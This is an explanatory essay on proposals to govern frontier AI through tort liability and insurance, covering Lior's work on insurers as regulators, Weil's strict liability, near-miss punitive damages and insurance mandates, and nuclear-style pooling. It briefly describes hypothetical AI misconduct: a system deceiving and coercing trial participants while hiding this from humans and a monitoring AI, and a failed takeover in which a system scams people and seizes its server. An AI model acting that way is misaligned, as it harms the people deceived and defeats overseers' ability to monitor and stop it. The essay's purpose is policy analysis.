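# Proposals to govern frontier AI through liability and mandatory insurance

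## How could insurance regulate AI, and what does Anat Lior propose?

Tort law lets a person harmed by another's wrong, other than a breach of contract, sue for money. Liability insurance pays such claims for the policyholder. Together they govern many ordinary risks, from driving to surgery, and some legal scholars think they could govern artificial intelligence as well. As early as 1996, Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry". As the legal scholar Anat Lior recounts in *Innovating Liability* (2023), his proposal would require programmers to obtain a certificate and pay a premium before they could sell an AI program.

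Proponents hope that developers who expect to pay for harm will take care to avoid it, and that insurers who have promised to pay will check that the developers do. In regulation by insurance, insurers use premiums, policy conditions and inspections to change how policyholders behave. Scholars disagree about how much new law this needs. Anat Lior, who teaches at Drexel University, would mostly build on existing insurance cover. Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout worry about catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and would require its developers to carry insurance.

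### Losses too large to pay

Most accident claims are based on negligence, which requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careful. The choice matters a lot for AI because a negligence claim depends on showing that the harm was foreseeable and that some human act caused it, and opaque models make both hard to show. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, an interview with Lior, highlights these two difficulties.

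Neither rule can make a defendant pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected liability is only $100 million, because a court can collect at most $100 billion. A precaution that removed the whole risk for $500 million would be worth twice its price to society, but it would cost the firm more than it saved in expected liability. Such a firm is called judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full court award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) counts this among the distortions that affect whether insurance reduces harm in a given industry.

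Moving from negligence to strict liability does not help here, because the problem is a lack of money rather than a lack of legal grounds. The firm also has no selfish reason to insure the other $900 billion, since it would be paying premiums against a loss that would otherwise fall on somebody else. This is one reason some proposals make cover compulsory.

### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

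Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, a firm might expect $20 million in losses and be able to cut them to $10 million with a safety measure that costs $5 million. Without insurance, it would buy the measure and come out $5 million ahead. If it were insured at a fixed premium, it would not buy the measure, because it would spend the $5 million and the insurer would keep the savings. The insured firm would gain from the measure only if the insurer tied the premium to the risk and lowered it by more than $5 million.

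Much therefore depends on what the insurer can see. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers currently cannot tell which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the safety controls that customers report actually exist.

Insurers find out mainly through underwriting, in which they assess a risk and decide whether to cover it, on what terms and at what price. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the usual tools: safety standards as a condition of cover, lower premiums for safer practice, audits or direct monitoring, and refusal to pay when a policyholder has broken the contract, for instance by acting recklessly. In *Insuring AI*, a set of slides on her work, Lior adds advice on preventing losses and the handling of claims. She also describes what insurers do outside any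 single contract, which includes writing private safety codes, paying for research, and pressing governments to adopt measures that work. As an example of such pressure, she cites airbags and seat belts, which insurers promoted before legislators required them.

Lior's favourite precedent is the steam boiler. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, when frequent boiler explosions were a public scandal. It counted about a thousand explosions between 1880 and 1886, with some 1,500 people killed or hurt. Boiler insurers gathered the first comprehensive statistics on which designs failed and sent engineers to inspect their customers' machines. According to the historian John Fabian Witt, on whom Lior relies, explosions fell sharply. This is a good case for regulation by insurance, but boiler insurers had two advantages that insurers of a rare AI catastrophe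 would lack. Boilers failed more than a hundred times a year, so the statistics accumulated quickly, and each failure wrecked only one site.

### Lior's 2022 proposal

In *Insuring AI*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lior (2022) criticizes the debate over AI liability for focusing on which legal rule to adopt and leaving out insurance. She mostly considers commercial harms, such as a security robot running over a toddler or a chatbot slandering someone. She sees two main obstacles to covering them. Insurers set premiums using records of past losses, and AI has a short record. AI systems are also opaque, so it is hard to tell why one failed or how likely it is to fail again.

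Lior answers both problems with what she calls the substitution effect: AI mostly takes over work that people already do and that insurers already cover. Motor insurers have decades of data on crashes, and malpractice insurers know what misdiagnosis costs, so they can start from those figures and correct them as AI losses come in. Early customers would overpay at first. The Italian scholar Andrea Bertolini had objected that the old data may become worthless once a robot does the job. Lior replies in the 2023 article that nobody would deploy the machine unless it were safer than the person, so the old figures should err on the high side. That seems right for self-driving cars, whose crashes per mile can be counted, but it is much less clear for a system that does things no person did before.

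Lior (2022) would extend existing compulsory insurance schemes, in particular those that compensate accident victims without proof of fault, to activities that AI takes over. She does not support a comprehensive mandate for businesses that make or use AI. She thinks a special AI insurance policy is unnecessary, and also impractical because regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and time to create one. Where the law does not require insurance, she expects most businesses with a large effect on the public to buy it anyway because they fear lawsuits.

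Lior takes no position on which liability regime should apply to AI, but she argues that strict liability would best ensure that insurers can regulate AI businesses, because firms that face it will want policies and will have to meet insurers' terms to get them. Her proposal therefore relies on a rule she does not advocate. If courts keep applying negligence and plaintiffs keep failing to prove it, firms will feel less need for insurance and insurers will have less influence over them.

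Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that making enterprises strictly liable would greatly increase duplicate cover, where more than one policy covers the same injury, and raise total spending on insurance. If the extra cost exceeded the value of the added safety, the people the rule is meant to protect could end up worse off. This argument is compatible with Lior's point about the influence of insurers, but it adds a cost to weigh against it.

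Lior's model is the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which extended compulsory car insurance to self-driving cars. If an insured automated car causes an accident, the insurer is liable for the damage; if the car has no insurance, the owner is. The victim does not have to work out whether the software, the sensor or the person in the seat was to blame. Lior prefers this to the approach under discussion in the European Union, where a 2017 European Parliament resolution suggested a compensation fund and a new compulsory insurance scheme for certain categories of robot. Faure and Li (2022) describe a later Parliament resolution that favours compulsory insurance for particular operators of high-risk AI.

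The British Act works because it extended an existing compulsory insurance scheme. No comparable scheme exists for training or releasing a general-purpose model. Under Lior's proposal, developers of such models would therefore buy insurance voluntarily, under pressure from whatever liability the courts impose.

### The virtuous cycle

The 2023 article extends the argument from AI to new technology in general. Lior describes a "virtuous cycle" in which technology, tort law and liability insurance each advance the others. A new machine causes a new kind of injury, courts decide who must pay, and those who might have to pay buy insurance. Sometimes insurers sell cover before any court has ruled, and this influences the rule because judges consider whether a defendant could have bought insurance. Lior's standard example is the car. Massachusetts made liability cover compulsory in 1927, despite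 opposition from insurers who feared having to insure everyone at inadequate rates, and nearly every other state eventually followed.

She offers three predictors of whether insurers will cover a new technology:

- whether they can make a profit on it
- what regulation exists or is on the way
- whether one event could trigger many policies at once

The last test is hard for frontier AI to meet. Insurers pool losses that happen independently, so that premiums from many customers cover the accidents of a few. If thousands of businesses run the same model and it fails everywhere in the same week, pooling does not protect the insurer. Profit also looks doubtful where insurers have no past losses to base prices on. Lior's own tests therefore suggest that a private market in catastrophic AI cover is unlikely to appear unaided, and she calls on regulators to guarantee that policies for new technologies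 are available.

Lior thinks most AI accidents will probably resemble car or workplace accidents more than nuclear or chemical attacks. In the rare cases where damage passes some cap, she expects governments to step in, as the United States does for nuclear power. She writes that new technologies rarely create an ability so novel that insurers cannot calculate the risk, though a footnote names the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI outruns human intelligence and control, as a potential exception. Both articles discuss the singularity separately from the main proposal. That is reasonable when writing about delivery robots, but it makes the scenarios that most trouble Weil and Trout peripheral to her argument, and her optimism about insurance shouldn't be read as covering them.

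### Her replies to critics

Lior acknowledges the risk of moral hazard, that insured parties will take less care, but offers several responses. Money cannot make up for every injury, so policyholders still have some reason to be careful. Some causes of loss, such as flaws in other people's software, are outside their control. Policies also exclude malicious and wanton conduct. Above all, insurers earn more when their customers have fewer accidents, which gives them a strong incentive to set conditions on coverage and monitor policyholders.

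The strongest of these answers is the argument from the insurer's profits, though it holds only as far as the insurer can observe and price what the policyholder does. The point about injuries that money cannot repair works well when the insured person is the one who gets hurt, but in liability insurance the victim is someone else. Lior notes in her own history of the subject that courts long distrusted liability policies for this reason. She also concedes that moral hazard may be worse with new technology, because insurers have not yet learned which behaviour to exclude.

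Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat dispute even that. They argue that each insurer gains in the short run when its own customers become safer, but that the industry as a whole would shrink if there were less danger to insure against. Lior grants that this might be true but answers that public and regulatory pressure makes insurers adopt safer technology anyway. Her answer therefore relies partly on regulators. She would probably accept this, since her slides call insurance a complement to tort law and legislation, "not a stand-alone solution".

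The opposite worry is that insurers will be too strict, and that firms will drop promising ideas to keep their policies. Lior replies that inventors built the steam engine, the aeroplane and the internet without waiting for insurance. She adds that insurers usefully deter an activity when they refuse to cover it because its social costs are too high. These two replies are hard to reconcile, because if inventors go ahead without insurance, a refusal deters nobody unless the law requires insurance for the activity. Insurers may also refuse simply because they cannot measure a risk, which is little evidence of whether the risk is worth taking.

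### What insurers told her

For *E/Insuring the AI Age* (2025), Lior interviewed underwriters, brokers, insurers, reinsurers and small to medium AI companies, mostly in the United States and Britain. The article cites conversations with at least thirteen people, held between June 2024 and February 2025. The broker WTW supported the research, and three of those quoted work there. Several others sell AI cover or plan to, and Lior discloses that she advises one such start-up, Testudo. The study shows a range of opinion in the industry, but can't show how common each opinion is.

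Much of Lior's analysis concerns "silent AI", meaning policies that neither include nor exclude harm from AI, so nobody knows whether they apply until there is a claim. Lior reviews twelve kinds of existing policy and finds gaps. For example, when Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, a traditional cyber policy might have paid outsiders for leaked personal data but not Samsung for the loss of its own secrets. Cover for technology companies' errors usually depends on negligence, which is hard to prove when no one can explain what the model did.

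Her interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs its own insurance policies, and their views roughly matched what they sell. Start-ups such as Armilla AI want policies that name AI expressly. A senior cyber specialist at WTW expected no dedicated AI policy "for years to come", and a colleague there doubted that anyone could define AI well enough to exclude it from existing cover. Customers saw little need for a new product while so few policies excluded AI. Lior draws no firm conclusion, but she notes that separate AI lines are already emerging, which is in slight tension with her 2022 view that none was needed.

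Pricing is a harder problem, because "the data simply is not there yet," she writes. Testudo's founders told her that evaluations of AI models poorly predict whether anyone will sue. If that holds up, it's a serious problem for regulation by insurance, because insurers price the chance of a claim, and premiums won't reward developers for passing safety tests that don't predict claims.

The products on sale are also small compared with the risks that worry Weil and Trout. Munich Re has backed vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. Armilla's warranty repays a customer up to the licence fee when a model fails. Lior quotes a Deloitte forecast that worldwide AI premiums will reach about $4.7 billion a year by 2032. At that rate, all insurers together would need about two centuries to collect the $1 trillion in the earlier example.

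Regulation could help or hurt the AI insurance market. In *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape*, Lior, Madhok and Calam (2025) observe that the risk categories in the EU's AI Act help insurers decide what to cover, while its heavy fines tend to bring stricter terms, higher premiums and sometimes exclusions. In *AI liability in practice*, which introduces a conversation recorded in summer 2025, Madhok and Lior (2026) still call much of the landscape unsettled and say insurers are experimenting through endorsements, which are clauses that amend an existing policy.

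Others draw more confident conclusions from the same market, but they disagree. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because policies that do not mention AI already cover AI liability and express cover will grow. CSIS sees insurers "regulating by withdrawal", and cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and strained five more. Lior's 2023 article predicted both developments, with insurers first excluding a new risk and then selling cover for it as a separate product. It is unclear whether they will sell such cover for the largest AI risks.

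Using Amazon as an example, Lior thinks the biggest technology companies are more likely than not to decline to rely on insurance, because their potential damages are so high and they can absorb losses themselves. If a company never buys a policy, an insurer can't influence its behavior by adjusting premiums or cancelling coverage.

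## How would Gabriel Weil make developers pay for catastrophes that have not happened?

Lior takes no position on which liability rule should apply to AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts with that question because he thinks current US law lets AI developers impose huge risks on strangers at little cost to themselves. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed charging developers for the catastrophes they risk as well as the injuries they cause.

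### Where current law falls short

To win a negligence case, an injured person must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this will be very hard while nobody knows how to build reliably safe systems. He adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, that courts don't count "not building it" as a precaution. In episode *28* of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, he compared this to driving. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether someone travelling alone needed an SUV. Product liability would help little, because a plaintiff who blames a design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm.

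Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could still bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from functioning. Weil calls risks of this size uninsurable and thinks they probably account for most of the expected harm from AI. It is unclear how large a harm must be to count as uninsurable. He told AXRP that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, though his paper treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would start with a low threshold for uninsurable harm and let a developer raise it by showing that it can buy more cover.

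Weil proposes strict liability to address the problem of proof. US law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Weil argues that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties also qualifies, so courts could extend the doctrine without a new statute. He doesn't expect them to do so by default, because few judges share his view of the danger.

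Even under strict liability, a developer cannot pay more than it has. For uninsurable risks, Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. If a system causes harm that the developer can afford to compensate, and does so in a way that suggests the outcome could have been far worse, the developer would pay for both that harm and the larger risk it took.

### The clinical trial

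In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, and they sue.

Suppose a court awards 100 participants $100,000 each in compensatory damages, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the developer would owe that amount in punitive damages, and each participant would receive another $20 million.

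Weil reasons that the developers got lucky. Perhaps the system had narrow goals or a short time horizon, so its faults showed in a minor incident. A system with broader goals might have behaved well until it could do more damage, and the developers probably could not have ruled that out when they deployed this one. They would owe much less if they could show they had good reason to be confident that its goals were narrow.

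### The formula

The participants in this example all suffer equally, so they split the punitive damages equally. For other cases, Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, meaning the probability of each such catastrophe multiplied by its size, added together.
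- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm, across all victims, that courts could compensate in practice.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this elasticity across all the compensable harms.

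CP/CT divides N among plaintiffs according to how badly each was hurt. EP/EA then shifts more of it to the plaintiffs whose injuries are most closely tied to the catastrophic risk.

Weil uses the example of a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction but doesn't put a dollar figure on it. The numbers below are illustrative and are not his. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them makes N equal to $80 billion. This ignores future generations. For a plaintiff with $2 million in compensatory damages, a CT of $100 million and a relative elasticity (EP/EA) of 1.5, the punitive award is $80 billion × ($2 million / $100 million) × 1.5, or $2.4 billion. That would be a strange windfall for one person, and Weil's paper considers diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

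Wrongful-death law also complicates valuing N, because in almost every state it ignores what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil pointed out on AXRP that, taken literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive to bring claims. He doubts any court would go that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

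### An ambiguity in CT

Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later in the same post he treats it as the compensable harm the system "has actually done". His clinical trial example uses the second meaning, because it spreads the whole $2 billion over injuries that have already happened.

The choice matters a lot when a near miss may never occur. Suppose the illustrative N is still $80 billion, with a 25% chance of a near miss that does $100 million of harm and a 75% chance of no compensable harm.

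| | CT as harm actually done | CT as harm expected in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $100 million | $25 million |
| Total punitive damages if the near miss happens | $80 billion | $320 billion |
| Expected punitive bill beforehand | $20 billion | $80 billion |

If CT means the harm actually done, the developer expects to pay only a quarter of what it should. If CT means the harm expected in advance, any award is four times as large, and the developer expects to pay the full $80 billion.

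Weil's definition of CT supports reading it as harm expected in advance. So does his stated purpose, which is to make a developer's expected damages match the harm it should expect to cause. His advice on estimating CT is a reasonable shortcut only when a near miss was almost certain.

Fixing this makes the punitive award itself too large to collect when near misses are rare, which recreates the problem Weil wanted punitive damages to solve. Few firms could pay $320 billion, and if the chance of a near miss were 1% instead of 25%, the award would be $8 trillion.

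### Catastrophes with no near miss

Some systems might give no warning before a catastrophe. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that his scheme would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. But he points out that a near miss doesn't have to happen, as long as developers believe one would probably come before the catastrophe. One example he gave on AXRP is a failed takeover, in which a system scams people online to gather resources and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. It is an open question whether dangerous systems would fail like this or wait until they could win. Weil sees no strong reason to expect them to wait, but he admits he doesn't know how likely different kinds of failure are.

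A related worry is that developers would train away the small failures without reducing the large risk. Weil accepts that this could happen, but replies in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity, so that punitive damages apply to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

The formula as written doesn't quite do this. It divides EP by EA, so elasticity only affects how plaintiffs share N. If every near miss were only weakly linked to the catastrophe, the ratios would still average about 1 and the developer would owe the same total.

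Defining CT as the harm expected in advance gives better protection. Halving the chance of a near miss would then double the award if one occurred, so the developer's expected punitive damages would stay the same. If CT meant the harm actually done, cutting the chance from 25% to 12.5% would save the developer $10 billion without making extinction any less likely. Neither definition helps if the developer eliminates near misses completely.

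### Can a jury estimate N?

Weil suggests estimating N from evaluations of the model. For each route to catastrophe, testers would estimate the probability that the model is capable of taking it, and the probability that it would do so if it could. Multiplying both probabilities by the harm and adding up the results for all the routes gives a lower bound on N, since testers will have missed some routes. Opposing experts would then argue about the estimates in front of the jury.

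The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or deploying the system. Weil says evaluators should not raise their probability estimates just because the near miss happened. Yet in his *Centerpiece* article, he counts the jury's knowledge of how the system failed as an advantage. The two claims are compatible only to the extent that the failure reveals what the developer should have known earlier.

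He has two main replies to people who think juries can't do this. First, any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size. Regulators have to make theirs earlier and with less information, and they also have to work out which precautions to require. Second, juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because a developer's behaviour depends on the award it expects on average.

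The comparison with regulators is fair up to a point. But a cheap precaution may be worth requiring whether the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, whereas on the figures above N would be $80 trillion at the higher risk and $80 billion at the lower. Jurors' errors also won't cancel out, because the developer keeps the difference when they guess too low but can't pay more than it has when they guess too high.

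The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of danger signs from a checklist that are present. This would leave jurors less discretion. Weil told AXRP that he finds Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary but would welcome a simpler rule that approximated his own.

### What courts would have to change

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs will be unable to prove in most AI cases. Courts also worry about due process when punitive damages are a high multiple of compensatory damages. The multiple is 200 in the clinical trial and 1,200 in the $2.4 billion example. Weil acknowledges in his summary that no precedent exists for basing an award on harm that did not occur.

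Weil argues for reform on the grounds that punitive damages exist mainly to deter conduct that compensatory damages don't deter enough, and that compensatory damages can deter too little even when there is no malice. The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts didn't adopt it. Weil told AXRP not to expect courts to adopt his either.

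The remaining option is for a state to drop the malice requirement by statute, and clear advance notice to developers might ease the constitutional concern. But Weil admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that if politicians ever seriously consider banning or pausing AI development, making companies pay for the risks they create will look moderate by comparison.

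### Should tort law come first?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. They argue that tort law can't deter harms larger than a company's resources, that victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular model, and that lawsuits can take years or decades.

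Weil replies that damages for near misses would address harms that no company could pay for, and that a statute could set the rules before any case arose. He also thinks regulators are good at enforcing known precautions but bad at making companies discover new ones, which matters when nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. Alongside tort law, he supports subsidies for safety research and mandatory insurance for developers, and he suggests that releasing model weights openly may need direct regulation. Both sides want liability and regulation, but they disagree about which to rely on more.

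In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main liability rule and disputes Weil's claim that negligence can't cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat an AI model differently. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He would also let juries infer negligence when a model malfunctions badly. If courts accept this, negligence will be easier to prove than Weil thinks.

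Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives firms worse incentives when they face bankruptcy. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion in harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of that harm, advanced measures cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures.

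Under strict liability, the firm's safety spending plus expected liability comes to $60 million with basic measures and $75 million with advanced ones, so it chooses the basic ones. Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the firm will buy them, because spending $50 million then frees it from liability. But if the court required the comprehensive measures, the firm would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. So negligence can improve on strict liability here, though neither rule leads the firm to do what is best for society. Weil's punitive damages are meant to make up this shortfall, so the argument is much stronger against strict liability alone than against his whole proposal.

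His point about evidence applies to the whole proposal. Strict liability makes it more costly for a company to discover that its product can cause harm, and Weil would calculate N partly from model evaluations, so a developer that tests thoroughly for catastrophic behaviour would produce evidence for plaintiffs. Weil would also hold developers to what they should have known, which weakens the incentive to avoid testing, but outsiders may find it hard to show what the missing tests would have revealed.

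Ramakrishnan also worries that a strictly liable developer would disable useful features, such as advice on safe doses of medicine, because it would pay for the harm but capture only part of the benefit. Weil would subsidise socially valuable AI separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy gives a developer no reason to keep a particular risky feature, and that legislatures are unlikely to create subsidies precise enough to provide one.

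### Objections to strict liability across the board

Geistfeld's objection about duplicate insurance concerns ordinary injuries, such as those a patient's health policy already covers. It is a serious objection to strict liability for all commercial AI, but it is weaker against punitive damages for near misses, because those damages address catastrophes that didn't happen and that health insurers therefore haven't covered.

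Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability* (*Boston College Law Review*), opposes strict liability for AI as a category. He argues that AI activities differ too much for one rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill, for example, is much less dangerous than a demolition robot. He also thinks negligence and product liability are more flexible than critics assume, and that no theory of tort law can justify separate rules just for AI. But he favours tailored legislation for activities that could cause a catastrophe. Weil would limit strict liability to systems whose properties are hard to predict or control, so the two scholars may not disagree much about frontier models.

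### The Future of Life Institute's bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures that takes up the strict liability half of Weil's approach. The bill declares developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and it voids contracts that shift this liability to their customers. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence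 is inside the developers' labs.

The bill has no punitive damages clause, although it preserves existing remedies. Its thresholds would also exclude many near misses, including Weil's clinical trial, with 100 injured participants and $10 million in harm. The bill would therefore make it easier to recover damages for disasters that a developer can afford, but would add little deterrence against those it can't. It doesn't require insurance either, so a developer could release a frontier model without showing that it could pay for any of the harm. Weil still favours combining strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements, which he was due to present together in a February talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

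## How would compulsory insurance for frontier developers work?

Weil's 2024 paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, introduced the insurance part of his package. Developers would have to hold liability insurance to train or deploy an advanced AI system. The minimum cover would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, which the developer would predict before training and measure before deployment. A developer convinced that its system was safe would still have to persuade an insurer, which would probably be more cautious because it would have to pay if the system caused harm.

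Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that an insurance mandate does little unless the law also makes developers liable. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If victims could recover for only one harm in ten, a fair premium would reflect only a tenth of the harm, however much coverage the law required. For the same reason, Weil and Arnold warn against broad safe harbors, which shield companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

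US law has not settled whether the developer or the user is liable when an AI agent does damage, and there are few precedents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants existing liability law to hold developers financially responsible.

### Weil's 2026 design

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) explains how Weil's 2024 proposal would work. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and followed rules of conduct. Insurers, not the government, would judge which models were safe, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, and would write safety requirements into their policies.

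An insurer would base the premium on how much computing power the developer used in training, how the model performed in capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer planned to deploy it. The insurer would charge more when the evidence was ambiguous, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate.

A policy would cover the developer as a whole and last a year. Minor model updates would fall under the existing policy, but three kinds of change would trigger a new assessment:

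- a new frontier training run
- a move from access through the developer's servers to releasing the model's weights
- capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated

The new assessment would have to come before any release of weights, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

Weil argues that the government would not need AI expertise under this system. That is doubtful if the minimum cover still rises with dangerous capabilities, because officials would have to decide how much cover to require for each capability. He gives no figure or formula for the minimum.

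He argues that the lack of past losses need not prevent insurance, noting that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents. He says insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell cover. The examples show that insurers will sell cover without data, but they don't show that the prices were accurate enough to guide safety spending.

### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

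Weil wrote the essay to oppose a rival form of private oversight. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make such oversight voluntary and protect developers who opt in from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

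Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his version into model legislation. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have given developers a liability shield if they met an accredited private body's standards. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would require very large developers to undergo ongoing assessments by licensed verifiers, according to BillTrack50.

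Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Companies selling securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and they shopped around for generous ratings. A lenient verifier wins repeat business and, unlike an insurer, doesn't have to pay claims.

Defenders of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the private company that certifies electrical products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid for fire damage. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he thinks this works because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, whereas much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who don't buy it.

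CSIS, in a Fathom-funded report, replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas governments would license the verifiers. Connecticut's new law bars verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they check. A pending Ohio bill would do the same, and would also cancel any legal protection that a developer obtained through misrepresentation. An insurer could use a verifier's findings and still have its own money at stake.

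Verifiers also have the advantage of needing no capital. They could inspect a developer for a trillion-dollar risk without being able to pay for the damage, and legislators could require such inspections now, while insurers offer developers little cover. Weil concedes that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

His objection still has force, because a verifier that is banned from owning shares may still want its contract renewed. Licensing agencies could address this by choosing which verifier each developer uses. Insurers face a similar temptation. An insurer that undercharges for a rare disaster collects premiums every year until the disaster comes, and Trout notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share. Weil's case for insurers is therefore much stronger for fairly frequent harms than for catastrophes.

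### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring rare disasters. CSIS describes the layers of coverage under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator carries private insurance. If the costs of an accident exceed that coverage, every operator in the industry pays an assessment after the event, and the federal government acts as a backstop.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this model to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not, for example, a business that used its AI model. This would reduce litigation and keep several insurers from having to reserve money for the same event.

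Trout would also cap liability. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap well above the developer's wealth would strengthen deterrence if the developer had to insure up to it. He sees little point in a cap much above $200 billion, because he expects that developers would then reduce their activity rather than take more care. That is a weak reason for a cap if the risk warrants less activity.

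He expects insurers to pool their capital because none could carry such losses alone. A pool has more reason than a competing insurer to give safety advice and fund research, because it has no competitors to copy the advice or benefit from the research. He also admires the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another. After one utility's top executives ignored its warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the executives' dismissal.

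Compulsory cover would also counter what Trout calls a winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Premiums would make them pay now for a danger they might otherwise give too little weight.

CSIS doubts that the nuclear scheme would transfer easily. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and overseen by one federal agency, and an accident happens in one place. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and it would be harder to certify that a qualifying event had occurred. The nuclear industry also had a strong public regulator throughout, so its safety record is not clear evidence that insurance improves safety.

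### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone. He first looks for distortions that lead firms to take too little care, then considers whether insurers could correct them enough to outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. The distortions he finds in frontier AI are judgment-proof firms, a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it.

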